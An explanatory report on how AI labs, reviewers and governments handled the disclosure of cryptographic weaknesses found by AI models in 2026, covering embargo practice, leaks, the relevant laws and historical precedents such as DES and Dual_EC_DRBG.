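The finder starts by confirming the flaw, since a false alarm wastes time and makes the next report easier to ignore. For a software bug, this usually means writing a program that triggers it. Checking a mathematical attack can take far longer. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the attack on seven-round AES and write the paper, and the company also consulted academics. It said in July that it was reaching the limits of its knowledge. A lab in that position needs outside experts to determine whether it has anything to report.

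The finder identifies who can act on the problem and sends them a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The two sides agree on a disclosure date. During the embargo, the owner writes and tests a fix, then publishes it with a warning to users. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time or a few weeks later, when most users have installed the update.

If many companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator can pass on the notice. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a way to attack WPA2, the standard that protects Wi-Fi. In mid-July he wrote to the makers of the products he had tested. When he then realised that the flaw was in the standard itself, he asked CERT/CC for help. It notified vendors broadly on 28 August, and he published on 16 October. Three months were enough because each maker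 could fix its own devices without waiting for anyone else.

### What the written policies cover

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish warnings, but sets no deadline. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Such deadlines became common because some vendors ignored reports for as long as the finder stayed quiet.

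OpenAI published a policy in June 2025 for flaws that its staff and AI tools find in other people's software. The policy leaves the timing of disclosure open by default, to avoid rushing the developers. Anthropic promised in April 2026 to wait no more than 135 days after reporting the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found before publishing the details.

| Policy | What it covers | Usual time before details come out | Mathematical weaknesses |
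|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) | Products and services | No fixed time | Not addressed separately |
| CERT/CC | Flaws in products, often from many vendors | 45 days | Timing may change if an established standard has to |
| Google Project Zero | Software and hardware products | 90 days to fix, then 30 more | Not addressed, but Google has a precedent |
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Software flaws the model finds | Up to 90 days plus 45 | Not addressed |
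| OpenAI (June 2025) | Other people's software | Open-ended | Not addressed |

Google set its precedent in February 2017, after its researchers and a Dutch institute produced the first two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Google published the result at once but, citing its ordinary disclosure policy, waited 90 days to release the code for making more such files. A 90-day delay was reasonable for SHA-1, because people had known for twelve years that it was weak and browsers had nearly finished dropping it, but it would have been far too short for a scheme that everybody still trusted.

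Anthropic wrote that it had followed "responsible disclosure procedures" for its July results. But it ended the same announcement by asking how researchers should react if a model found an attack that immediately affected real systems, and said academia, government and industry would have to help answer that question. By December Anthropic was withholding weaknesses in deployed cryptography, apparently still without a written policy for such a case.

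### An algorithm without an owner

Suppose a lab found a serious weakness in AES. The maintainers of cryptographic libraries, the makers of browsers, phones and chips, and the operators of thousands of systems that depend on them could change the devices that use the cipher. NIST could revise the standard, but neither it nor the cipher's designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, could change those devices. Many of the systems would also need new protocols, which the IETF writes by open discussion on public mailing lists.

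Most people who receive private notice don't need to know how the attack works. A browser maker needs the name of the algorithm and a date for switching it off. A standards body needs an estimate of the computing resources the attack requires and some reason to believe it. Only the cryptographers who check the result need the full paper. A lab can therefore limit the method to a few people and give the rest only what they need to act, which makes the method less likely to leak. Many people will still learn the algorithm's name, though, and a capable rival who hears it will know where to look for an attack.

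Private notice also tends not to reach everyone in the supply chain. In February 2017 researchers told the chipmaker Infineon that its software generated weak RSA keys, and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Estonia had put Infineon's chips in about 750,000 identity cards, but its government heard of the problem only at the end of August, from the researchers. One company was responsible for that flaw, whereas a weakness in RSA itself would affect far more organisations, and nobody has a list of them.

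A 90-day deadline makes little sense for a flaw in an algorithm. Designing and standardising post-quantum key exchange for the internet took ten years, about forty times as long. The deadline is also a threat to tell a slow vendor's customers that it hasn't fixed a flaw, but when the flaw is in an algorithm, early publication would mostly hurt people who had no say in the delay.

A lab could instead tie publication to events. For example, it might release a method once nearly all web traffic has moved to another scheme, or as soon as there is good evidence that somebody else has found the attack. This would fit the pace of migration better, but vendors may delay without a known deadline. A public warning and a latest possible publication date would keep some pressure on them.

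Early notice is valuable to those who receive it, so choosing who gets it is partly a commercial decision. Cloudflare was briefed on the December findings, according to its chief executive. Smaller network companies had to work from the agencies' public statement. Telling the largest operators first protects the most users quickly, but it also gives those operators a selling point. A lab can reduce the unfairness by telling everyone in a given role at the same time, as CERT/CC does with vendors.

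### HAWK

HAWK was an easy case for private notice because its designers had submitted it to NIST under their own names, nobody had deployed it, and the attack could be checked on an ordinary computer.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers |
| Before 28 July | Anthropic gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners |
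| 28 July | Anthropic published the paper with demonstration code and coordinated a notice on NIST's public mailing list |
| 29 July | The designers withdrew HAWK |

Anthropic gives only the month in which it told the designers, so they had between 28 and 57 days' notice before the release. It is less clear when NIST learned of the attack. The public mailing list got the news on the day of the release, but NIST, as part of the US government, may have seen an advance copy. Anthropic has not said which agencies did.

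The designers withdrew HAWK only a day after publication, so they had probably decided to do so during the embargo. HAWK had no users to protect, but the private notice let the people best able to spot a mistake check the claim before it became public and prepare a response. Anyone else who studied HAWK in those weeks was working on a scheme that its designers knew to be weaker than advertised, though the delay was short for a competition that began in 2022.

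### The lattice papers

The lattice papers had a shorter embargo that went much worse. The Cryptography Incident Review Group and Otto both say Anthropic shared its drafts on 16 November. Most of the other details come from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, through Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained.

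| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 16 November | About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT (Drake) |
| 16 November | Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government |
| 25 November | First planned publication date (Drake) |
| 27 November | Second planned date, chosen because of Thanksgiving (Drake) |
| 28–29 November | Rumours spread over the weekend, and the review group's website came to public notice |
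| 30 November | Kobeissi said he had a copy, the title leaked, and Anthropic published |

If Drake's dates are right, the paper was due on the same day that Aaronson wrote of "bombshells" in cryptography. On the original schedule, readers of his post would have had a public explanation within hours. Instead, the rumours circulated for five days, four of them over a holiday weekend.

The reviewers made useful progress in those two weeks. Drake's account, reported by Basis Desk, is that Anthropic's estimate of the number of operations the attack needs fell from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000 before publication. An attack of either size is far from feasible, so the change made no difference to anyone's security. But it is a reason to be careful with first estimates. If the early figure had come out alone, the reduction would have looked like a dramatic new advance a few days later. The reviewers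 also had an assessment ready on the day of publication, when journalists and security teams needed one.

They could probably have done the same work with the papers already public, or with a one-sentence announcement that a theoretical result on post-quantum cryptography was coming. Drake said the package contained roughly 26 results. Anthropic published four papers, and it isn't clear whether they include all of those results.

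### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Drake says that Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of EPFL, a university in Lausanne, founded CIRG to bring AI labs, NIST and academic cryptographers together. On its website, CIRG offers advice on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected and plan for resilience. It lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most are professors, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. A few work wholly or partly in industry.

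The group became publicly known through Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896 with Claude and who is not one of its 21 members. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) credits Weis with announcing the group on X. But Weis then wrote that the group was independent and "not an Anthropic group", and that nobody should take his post as an announcement.

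Nothing public contradicts him about the group's independence. It published its assessment on its own site, and in doing so asked all the labs to describe their failed attacks, which they rarely do. But a group can be independent of a company's management and still depend on the company for information. Anthropic decided what to send, when and to whom. Reviewers can check a proof that a lab gives them, but not whether the lab has given them everything. The group's statement covers only findings that Anthropic shared with "several of us", and it attributes to Anthropic the claim that the company found no better non-quantum attack.

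The group called its statement an initial assessment. It described the quantum attack as Anthropic's claim and focused on the resources the attack would need if it worked. Nothing public suggests the group has seen the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government.

It also has no power over anyone, so it can't make a lab hand over a result, delay a paper or order a vendor to issue an update. Otto noted on 29 November that the group's site did not explain how it chose incidents, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. Its influence comes from its members' reputations, which count for a lot in cryptography, but a hospital's IT department may never have heard of them.

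Any such panel will have a conflict of interest, because the people who best understand the schemes also have strong reasons to hope that they survive. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He and Chris Peikert, another member, were also among the inventors of one of the structured-lattice problems that the new attack concerns. In this case, there is little sign that those interests biased the group's advice. It urged NIST to standardise schemes based on other designs, even if they were less efficient, which would make lattices less dominant.

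The panel is strong in lattices and proof systems, as one would expect from its first case, but has few members who run systems that use cryptography. The listed affiliations include no browser maker or certificate authority, so the panel is better placed to judge how bad an attack is than how fast the world could respond. They also include no institution in China, Japan or South Korea, although those countries use much of the same cryptography.

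Drake thought the circle of reviewers was too large. Others found the timing absurd, because the group's website appeared in the middle of a panic with a list of eminent names, a link marked as a forthcoming statement and no explanation. A parody site, CIRGRGRGRGRGRG, soon offered a group to review the group that reviewed the review group, and promised a "forthcoming statement of the forthcoming statement". The mockery was fair. The group would have caused much less trouble if it had added one line saying what kind of result was under review, or had launched the site a day later with the statement.

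### How the embargo leaked

Nobody seems to have leaked the method, but news that something existed got out in several small pieces, including Weis's post and the hash of the paper's title. Three people told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement on post-quantum encryption. A US government source told New Scientist that the work was theoretical. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists vague posts by employees among the clues, along with researchers' claims to have seen the findings.

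Kobeissi was one of those researchers. In a post reproduced in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that he had "obtained a copy" but would leave the details to Anthropic because he didn't want to be rude to the authors. He didn't say who had given it to him. He revealed that the result existed but otherwise respected the embargo. He also ruled out RSA as the system affected, which calmed people more than the official silence had.

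The vaguest leaks did the most harm. Readers who saw a link to a review group learned that experts had found something worth reviewing, but had to guess what it was. On 28 November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt it had to publish a post saying it had seen no specific, actionable information about a practical threat. Neither Coinbase nor any other company whose customers were asking could say more.

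Drake blamed carelessness, not malice. According to Basis Desk, he said the reviewers should have used an encrypted messenger such as Signal instead of the workplace chat service Slack. That is sensible advice for protecting the papers, since an administrator or an intruder can read a Slack workspace, but it would not have stopped Weis or Hoskinson, who both posted publicly on purpose.

The number of people matters more. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any two-week period, independently of the others. A secret known to 20 people then has an 82% chance of lasting two weeks, and one known to 100 people has a 37% chance. Nobody has said how many people Anthropic briefed, but they included Hoskinson, who runs a cryptocurrency company and is not in the review group.

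Under the same assumption, 20 people would have about one chance in six million of keeping a secret through a three-year embargo. For even odds, each person's leak rate would have to be less than a twentieth of the assumed one. People don't leak at a constant rate, and IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, but they were two disciplined organisations working before social media. A lab that wants to withhold a method until users have migrated cannot handle it the way Anthropic handled the lattice papers.

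Outsiders can also end an embargo by guessing the secret. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. Vendors prepared fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it on 6 August. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, who had not been briefed, worked out most of the flaw from public information. A security firm that knew the details then published a confirmation by mistake. The fixes had been out for two weeks, which limited the damage. Outsiders could guess a cryptographic weakness years before most users have the fix.

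### What a lab can do about leaks

The simplest precaution is to tell fewer people and give the full paper only to those who must check it. Each recipient should know who else has it, so they know whom they can discuss it with. A lab can also give each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced.

One of the lattice leaks had a purely technical fix. If Hoskinson had added a long random string to the paper's title before hashing it, nobody could have tested guesses at the title against the hash he posted. After publication, he could have revealed the title and the string together to prove just as well that he had known the title when he posted the hash.

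Recipients also need an honest answer to give when people ask about the result. Aaronson wrote that his offence was refusing to lie when readers of his blog asked him directly. Someone who has agreed to an embargo can say that they don't discuss unpublished work, but only if they say it every time, even when they know nothing. People who have only heard about the result haven't agreed to an embargo.

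Above all, the lab should decide what it will do if the result leaks before it sends out the first draft. If the result endangers nobody, the lab can publish immediately. Anthropic had finished papers and a nearly finished review by the weekend of 28 November, so it had this option. If the result is a practical attack, the lab must still withhold the method after a leak, but it can have a short statement ready with the name of the affected algorithm and instructions for users, and it can release nearly finished fixes early.

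### Conflicts of interest and rival labs

A frightening result advertises a lab's model, and the lab may also sell the tools that people buy in response. But the lab loses customers' trust if the result looks reckless. Reviewers also have a stake, because some designed the schemes under attack and others advise or work for companies whose products rely on them. Anyone who learns early that a widely used signature scheme is weak could profit by selling cryptocurrency before the public knows.

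Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few experts. A panel can instead disclose its members' interests, let a scheme's designers answer questions without writing the verdict, and publish any disagreement. It can also forbid trading during an embargo. Reviewers' pay should not depend on their conclusion, and ideally should not come from the lab whose result they are reviewing. According to Drake, organisers hope to turn a second version of the review group into an independent nonprofit, which could employ staff and sign confidentiality agreements in its own name. It would still receive only what the labs chose to send.

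Two labs may hold the same secret result without knowing it. If one plans to publish in six months and the other wants to wait three years, the result will become public in six months. Each lab also fears losing credit for the discovery, which encourages both to publish early. The obvious solution is for the labs to discuss their results directly, but that would reveal to a competitor which problems their unreleased models can solve.

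When two parties report the same software flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can notice that the reports match. A coordinator for cryptographic results could do the same. Each lab would file the name of the algorithm, an estimate of the resources the attack would need, and a dated hash of its paper combined with a random string. The hash would let the lab prove priority later without racing to publish. The coordinator would tell the labs only that they had found the same weakness and needed a common disclosure date. Its records would be very valuable to attackers, so it would have to be very well defended and keep as little detail as possible.

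The labs could agree in advance on how to end the embargo. For instance, any member who sees signs of a leak or an outside discovery could be required to tell the others within a day. The agreement should cover only the flaw, the people to notify and the date, because competition authorities may take an interest if competitors start discussing when to release their models.

Companies can give public advice without such arrangements. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that OpenAI, Apple, Amazon and other rivals joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. None of them had to show another its research to do so. For private notice, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported to officials and seem to have relied on the US government as their go-between.

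## Dealing with governments

Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, though no public American law clearly required them to. Once the government has such a result, few rules limit what it may do with it. No law clearly lets officials stop a private company from publishing mathematics it developed with its own money. The labs have still consulted officials about what to publish, and have even stopped some research at their request, so the law mainly affects how easily a lab could refuse.

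### Whether a lab has to report

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is the nearest thing to a general federal commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has since interpreted it more broadly, saying in a statement of 5 December that the labs must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). But a promise to act responsibly doesn't specify which results a lab must hand over, to whom or by when, and breaking a voluntary promise carries no legal penalty. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making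 the accord binding.

Marin Ivezic notes in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* that the executive order of 22 June will require some federal contractors to run programmes that report cryptographic vulnerabilities to the government. Such programmes usually cover flaws in a company's own products. How officials write the rule will determine whether these also cover weaknesses in widely used algorithms.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers model thefts and losses of control that injure people, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it does not cover a theorem found during a test. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic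 risks they see in using their models internally, and these might have to mention dangerous cryptanalysis. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, likewise requires developers to report safety incidents, within 72 hours.

Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that the government had not published its rules for evaluating AI models. Only the participants know whether those rules require a lab to hand over what a model finds during an evaluation.

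The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so an attack known only to the lab that found it doesn't count. Anyone may report other vulnerabilities.

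From December 2027, the same law will also bar manufacturers from putting a product with a known exploitable vulnerability on the EU market. A lab that sold an app protected by RSA while privately holding a practical attack on RSA would have trouble arguing that it didn't know of the vulnerability. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, which would remove most of the problem for them.

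China's rule is much stricter. Since September 2021, companies that make network products for the Chinese market have had to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the government promptly.

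As worded, the Chinese rule covers flaws in products, so it does not cover a factoring algorithm itself. Officials might still stretch it to cover a mathematician in Beijing who found a fast one, since nearly every network product contains something the algorithm would break. American officials would have a harder time finding a rule to apply.

### Whether a government can stop publication

The US government cannot classify a private lab's result at will. Under Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The NSA can therefore classify its own analysis of a lab's attack, but this does not make the lab's paper classified. The exception in US law is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and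 Congress has never passed an equivalent for cryptography.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventors, but only those who apply for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time, renewable without limit. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. A lab can stay outside the Act by not applying, and it would have little reason to apply because US courts don't allow patents on abstract mathematics and there is no market for licences to attack RSA.

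The Commerce Department's export controls cover equipment and software designed to defeat cryptography, along with the technical information needed to develop them. An unpublished attack on a real cipher could well be information of that kind. But the regulations exclude anything "published", and posting a paper where anybody can download it counts as publishing, so the lab needs no licence to post it. Posting some encryption source code does require an e-mail to the Commerce Department and the NSA.

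Because of this exclusion, a lab that keeps a result secret as a precaution faces more restrictions than one that publishes it. It may need a licence to send the result abroad, including to the French government, or even to show it to certain foreign employees in its own office, though an exception covers most staff of US companies. The exclusion also covers drafts that authors send to reviewers and intend to publish, so Anthropic could circulate its lattice papers to cryptographers in Switzerland. The methods behind the December warning probably don't qualify, because neither lab has said it will publish them.

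A separate rule from September 2024 restricts the sharing of quantum technology. Ivezic says it carries a presumption of denial for nationals of some countries. The rule matters to a company building a quantum computer, but much less to one that has proved a theorem about what such a computer could do.

Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the export regulations under the First Amendment. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A district judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one. The panel found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and did not provide for prompt review by a judge.

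Bernstein's case is weaker as a precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to hear the case again, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but that court's decisions don't bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Bernstein also wanted to publish a program for protecting messages, and a judge might be less sympathetic to someone publishing a working attack on the world's banks.

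The government would still face a difficult case in court. In 1971 it failed to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the Supreme Court requires an exceptionally strong case for blocking speech in advance. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. The judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which wouldn't apply to a cryptography paper. Even so, a sympathetic judge might well delay publication for a few months, and a lab with government contracts may not want to fight the case.

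| Rule | What it covers | Effect on an unpublished mathematical attack |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (2026) | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | No published duty to report it |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Contractors' vulnerability reporting | Unclear until officials write the rule |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (California, New York) | Safety incidents | A discovery alone is not an incident |
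| US classification order | Information the government owns or controls | Covers the government's analysis, not the lab's original |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Patent applications | None unless the lab applies for a patent |
| US export controls | Unpublished technology for defeating cryptography | May restrict sharing it with foreigners, but not publishing it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws in products | No duty to report until somebody exploits it |
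| China's 2021 rule | Flaws in network products | None on its wording, though officials could read it broadly |

### Requests that are hard to refuse

The US government has obtained a lot without using any of these laws. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not say whether every lab had agreed to the administration's request to pause cryptographic work. Reuters reported on 6 December that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had. According to the summary of the Reuters report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and Google brought its work almost to a standstill in November. The Information had reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused. The pause evidently didn't cover publication, since Anthropic released its lattice papers the same day.

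The NSA now wants a more permanent arrangement. Reuters' sources said that it was considering three rules and had already shown them to the companies. The first would require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work. The second would give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The third would require companies to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* also mentions the third proposal.

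Nobody has explained what legal authority these rules would rest on. The NSA can set requirements for classified and military networks, but it does not regulate private companies. The Commerce Department could control access to models, as it did in June. Congress could pass a law, or the companies could agree to the rules voluntarily.

Clearances would change a lab's legal position, because a person who receives one signs a contract to protect classified information. People with access to the most sensitive kinds usually have to let the government read their writing before they publish it. In 1980, in *Snepp v. United States*, the Supreme Court enforced such a contract against a former CIA officer, even though the government didn't claim that his book contained any secrets. A lab whose cryptographers all hold clearances would find it much harder to use Bernstein's argument, because its own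 staff would have agreed to limits on what they can publish.

The companies object to the proposed controls. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry and independent experts think the controls would damage national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes in its headline the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The labs' joint statement on 5 December had already defended their testing as good practice. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the companies had seen the proposals by then, as seems likely, they probably cited her view to argue against the controls.

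The labs have already moved towards the NSA on one point. They said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who may do the research and who sees the results first.

A lab that refused would be taking a risk. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in an order that Ivezic dates to 12 June. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Ivezic thinks the government could use the same powers to stop a lab from publishing a cryptanalytic result. That overstates the law, because publishing a paper has legal protections that selling access to a model does not. But even without an order about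 a paper, a company that earns its money from models would see that refusing could lead to restrictions on them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime".

### What the government may do with the result

When a US agency learns of a flaw that the public doesn't know about, it can tell whoever is able to fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The agency submits the flaw to a board of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Department of Defense, which the NSA is part of. The NSA provides the board's secretariat. If the board can't agree, it votes, and an agency that loses can take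 the dispute to the National Security Council.

Under the charter, the board must consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, and whether users could and would install a fix. It weighs these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and foreign partners if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. The board is to presume that disclosure is usually right, but it can choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy, such as advising users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or telling allied governments in secret.

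According to the first public figures, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, ten of which had been through the process in earlier years. The government has not published how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the disclosure rate.

The process may not cover a mathematical attack supplied by a company. The charter refers to flaws that the government "discovers", and a lab's report is not obviously a discovery by the government. It also defines these flaws as unknown to the vendor, but RSA has no vendor. It makes an exception where an agreement with a partner restricts what the government may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool without learning how it worked. Agencies can therefore avoid a review through the terms on which they acquire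 a secret.

No public document shows that the December findings went through the process. Even if they did, the board could decide only what the government does. A lab that has signed nothing can still publish its own result, which gives it some bargaining power until it hands over the method. Before then, it could ask the government to commit in writing to defensive use, a review within a fixed time and a date for telling allies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether it asked for any such commitment.

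The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might have helped. It allows the government to use threat information shared by companies only for certain purposes, such as defending networks and investigating some crimes, and foreign espionage isn't one of them. The Act's broad definition of a vulnerability might cover a flaw in an algorithm. But a lab would have had to share its result under the Act to benefit, and Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily.

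Ivezic has called for an equities process designed for quantum cryptanalysis, with published criteria and a bias toward disclosing what defenders need. His argument applies equally to attacks that run on ordinary computers. The 2017 charter assumes that a company can fix a flaw within weeks of hearing about it. A board reviewing an attack on RSA would need to reconsider its decision every few months for years, as users migrated and rival labs caught up.

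### One agency with two jobs

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and also breaks into other people's. These two jobs conflict for most software flaws, because a fix protects Americans but also shuts the agency out of foreign computers that run the same program. The agency has long looked for weaknesses that don't force this choice because only the NSA has the skill or computing power to exploit them. Its staff call these NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

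A very expensive attack on a common algorithm could look like such a case. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told reporters that he did not expect criminals to be able to use the new discovery. He said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This is good news for bank customers, but it is also the kind of weakness that an intelligence agency would most like to keep, at least until a rival state can afford to exploit it too.

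The NSA's conduct so far suggests that its defenders have had a lot of influence. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. An agency interested only in spying would have kept quiet and let everyone keep using the weak algorithms. But the warning doesn't rule out spying, since the method is still secret and the traffic of foreign organisations that are slow to replace the algorithms will stay readable for longer than federal agencies' traffic.

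Some countries separate defensive security work from intelligence gathering. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has been independent of the foreign intelligence service since 1991. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and offensive sides more closely. A US lab could report to NIST or to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Either would probably need the NSA's help to judge the attack, though, since VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

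### The voluntary review of 1981

The US government last tried to see cryptography papers before publication about 45 years ago. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that speakers at a coming conference might violate arms-export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented papers at the conference that his students had been due to give, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend. The following year George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order. After protests, the government withdrew the order within about two months.

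The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then proposed a dialogue. In February 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review, with Davida dissenting. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold it. They could appeal to an advisory committee, and were still free to ignore the request. Some researchers took part, many didn't, and the field kept publishing.

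The scheme did little harm because academics could refuse without penalty. Hundreds of people in many countries could work on the subject, and a Stanford professor didn't need the NSA's goodwill to keep a salary. In 2026 the most capable models belong to a few companies, and the government can hurt all of them in other ways, so they would find it much harder to refuse a review that is voluntary on paper. The government also has a stronger case now, because the labs hold attacks on cryptography that people already use. In 1981 it was mostly trying to slow research that would help people protect their messages.

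A 1987 case again showed the limits of secrecy orders. The US Army obtained one covering an identification method invented by Adi Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The inventors were foreigners working outside the United States, and they had already lectured on the method abroad. The government quickly rescinded the order, reportedly with help from the NSA, which by then had evidently become more selective about which disputes to take on.

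### Differential cryptanalysis and a short key

IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret at the NSA's request from 1974, and the company's Don Coppersmith confirmed this only in 1994. He explained that publication would have revealed a technique powerful against many ciphers, and that the United States would have lost its lead over other countries.

Both of the agency's jobs shaped DES. The agency let IBM give the cipher excellent defences against differential cryptanalysis, an attack nobody else knew about, but it also persuaded the company that a shorter key would do. The final key had 56 bits instead of the 64 IBM had considered, which made exhaustive search, the simplest attack, 256 times faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

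IBM's position in 1974 differed from that of a lab in 2026 in two important ways. IBM could fix DES quietly before anyone used it, while today's weaknesses are in systems that billions of people rely on and that nobody can repair without telling their owners. The NSA also already knew about differential cryptanalysis, so IBM gave it no new capability. Whitehouse said that the December discovery "is new". If he meant that it was new to the intelligence agencies too, the labs gave them a capability they had lacked. But his words don't settle the matter, because if his colleagues had known for years, he would probably not have said so.

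### Dual_EC_DRBG and the cost of lost trust

Cryptographic systems need random numbers that nobody can predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was slow, and nobody had properly explained the origin of the two fixed points it used on an elliptic curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have known a secret relationship between them and used it to predict the generator's output.

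The generator stayed in the standard for years. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then told people to stop using the generator. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

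The weakness did not remain exclusive to its presumed owner. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own point, and in 2012 somebody broke into the company's code and replaced that point with another. Juniper did not find the change until 2015. Whoever made it could probably read traffic that customers thought the firewalls were protecting.

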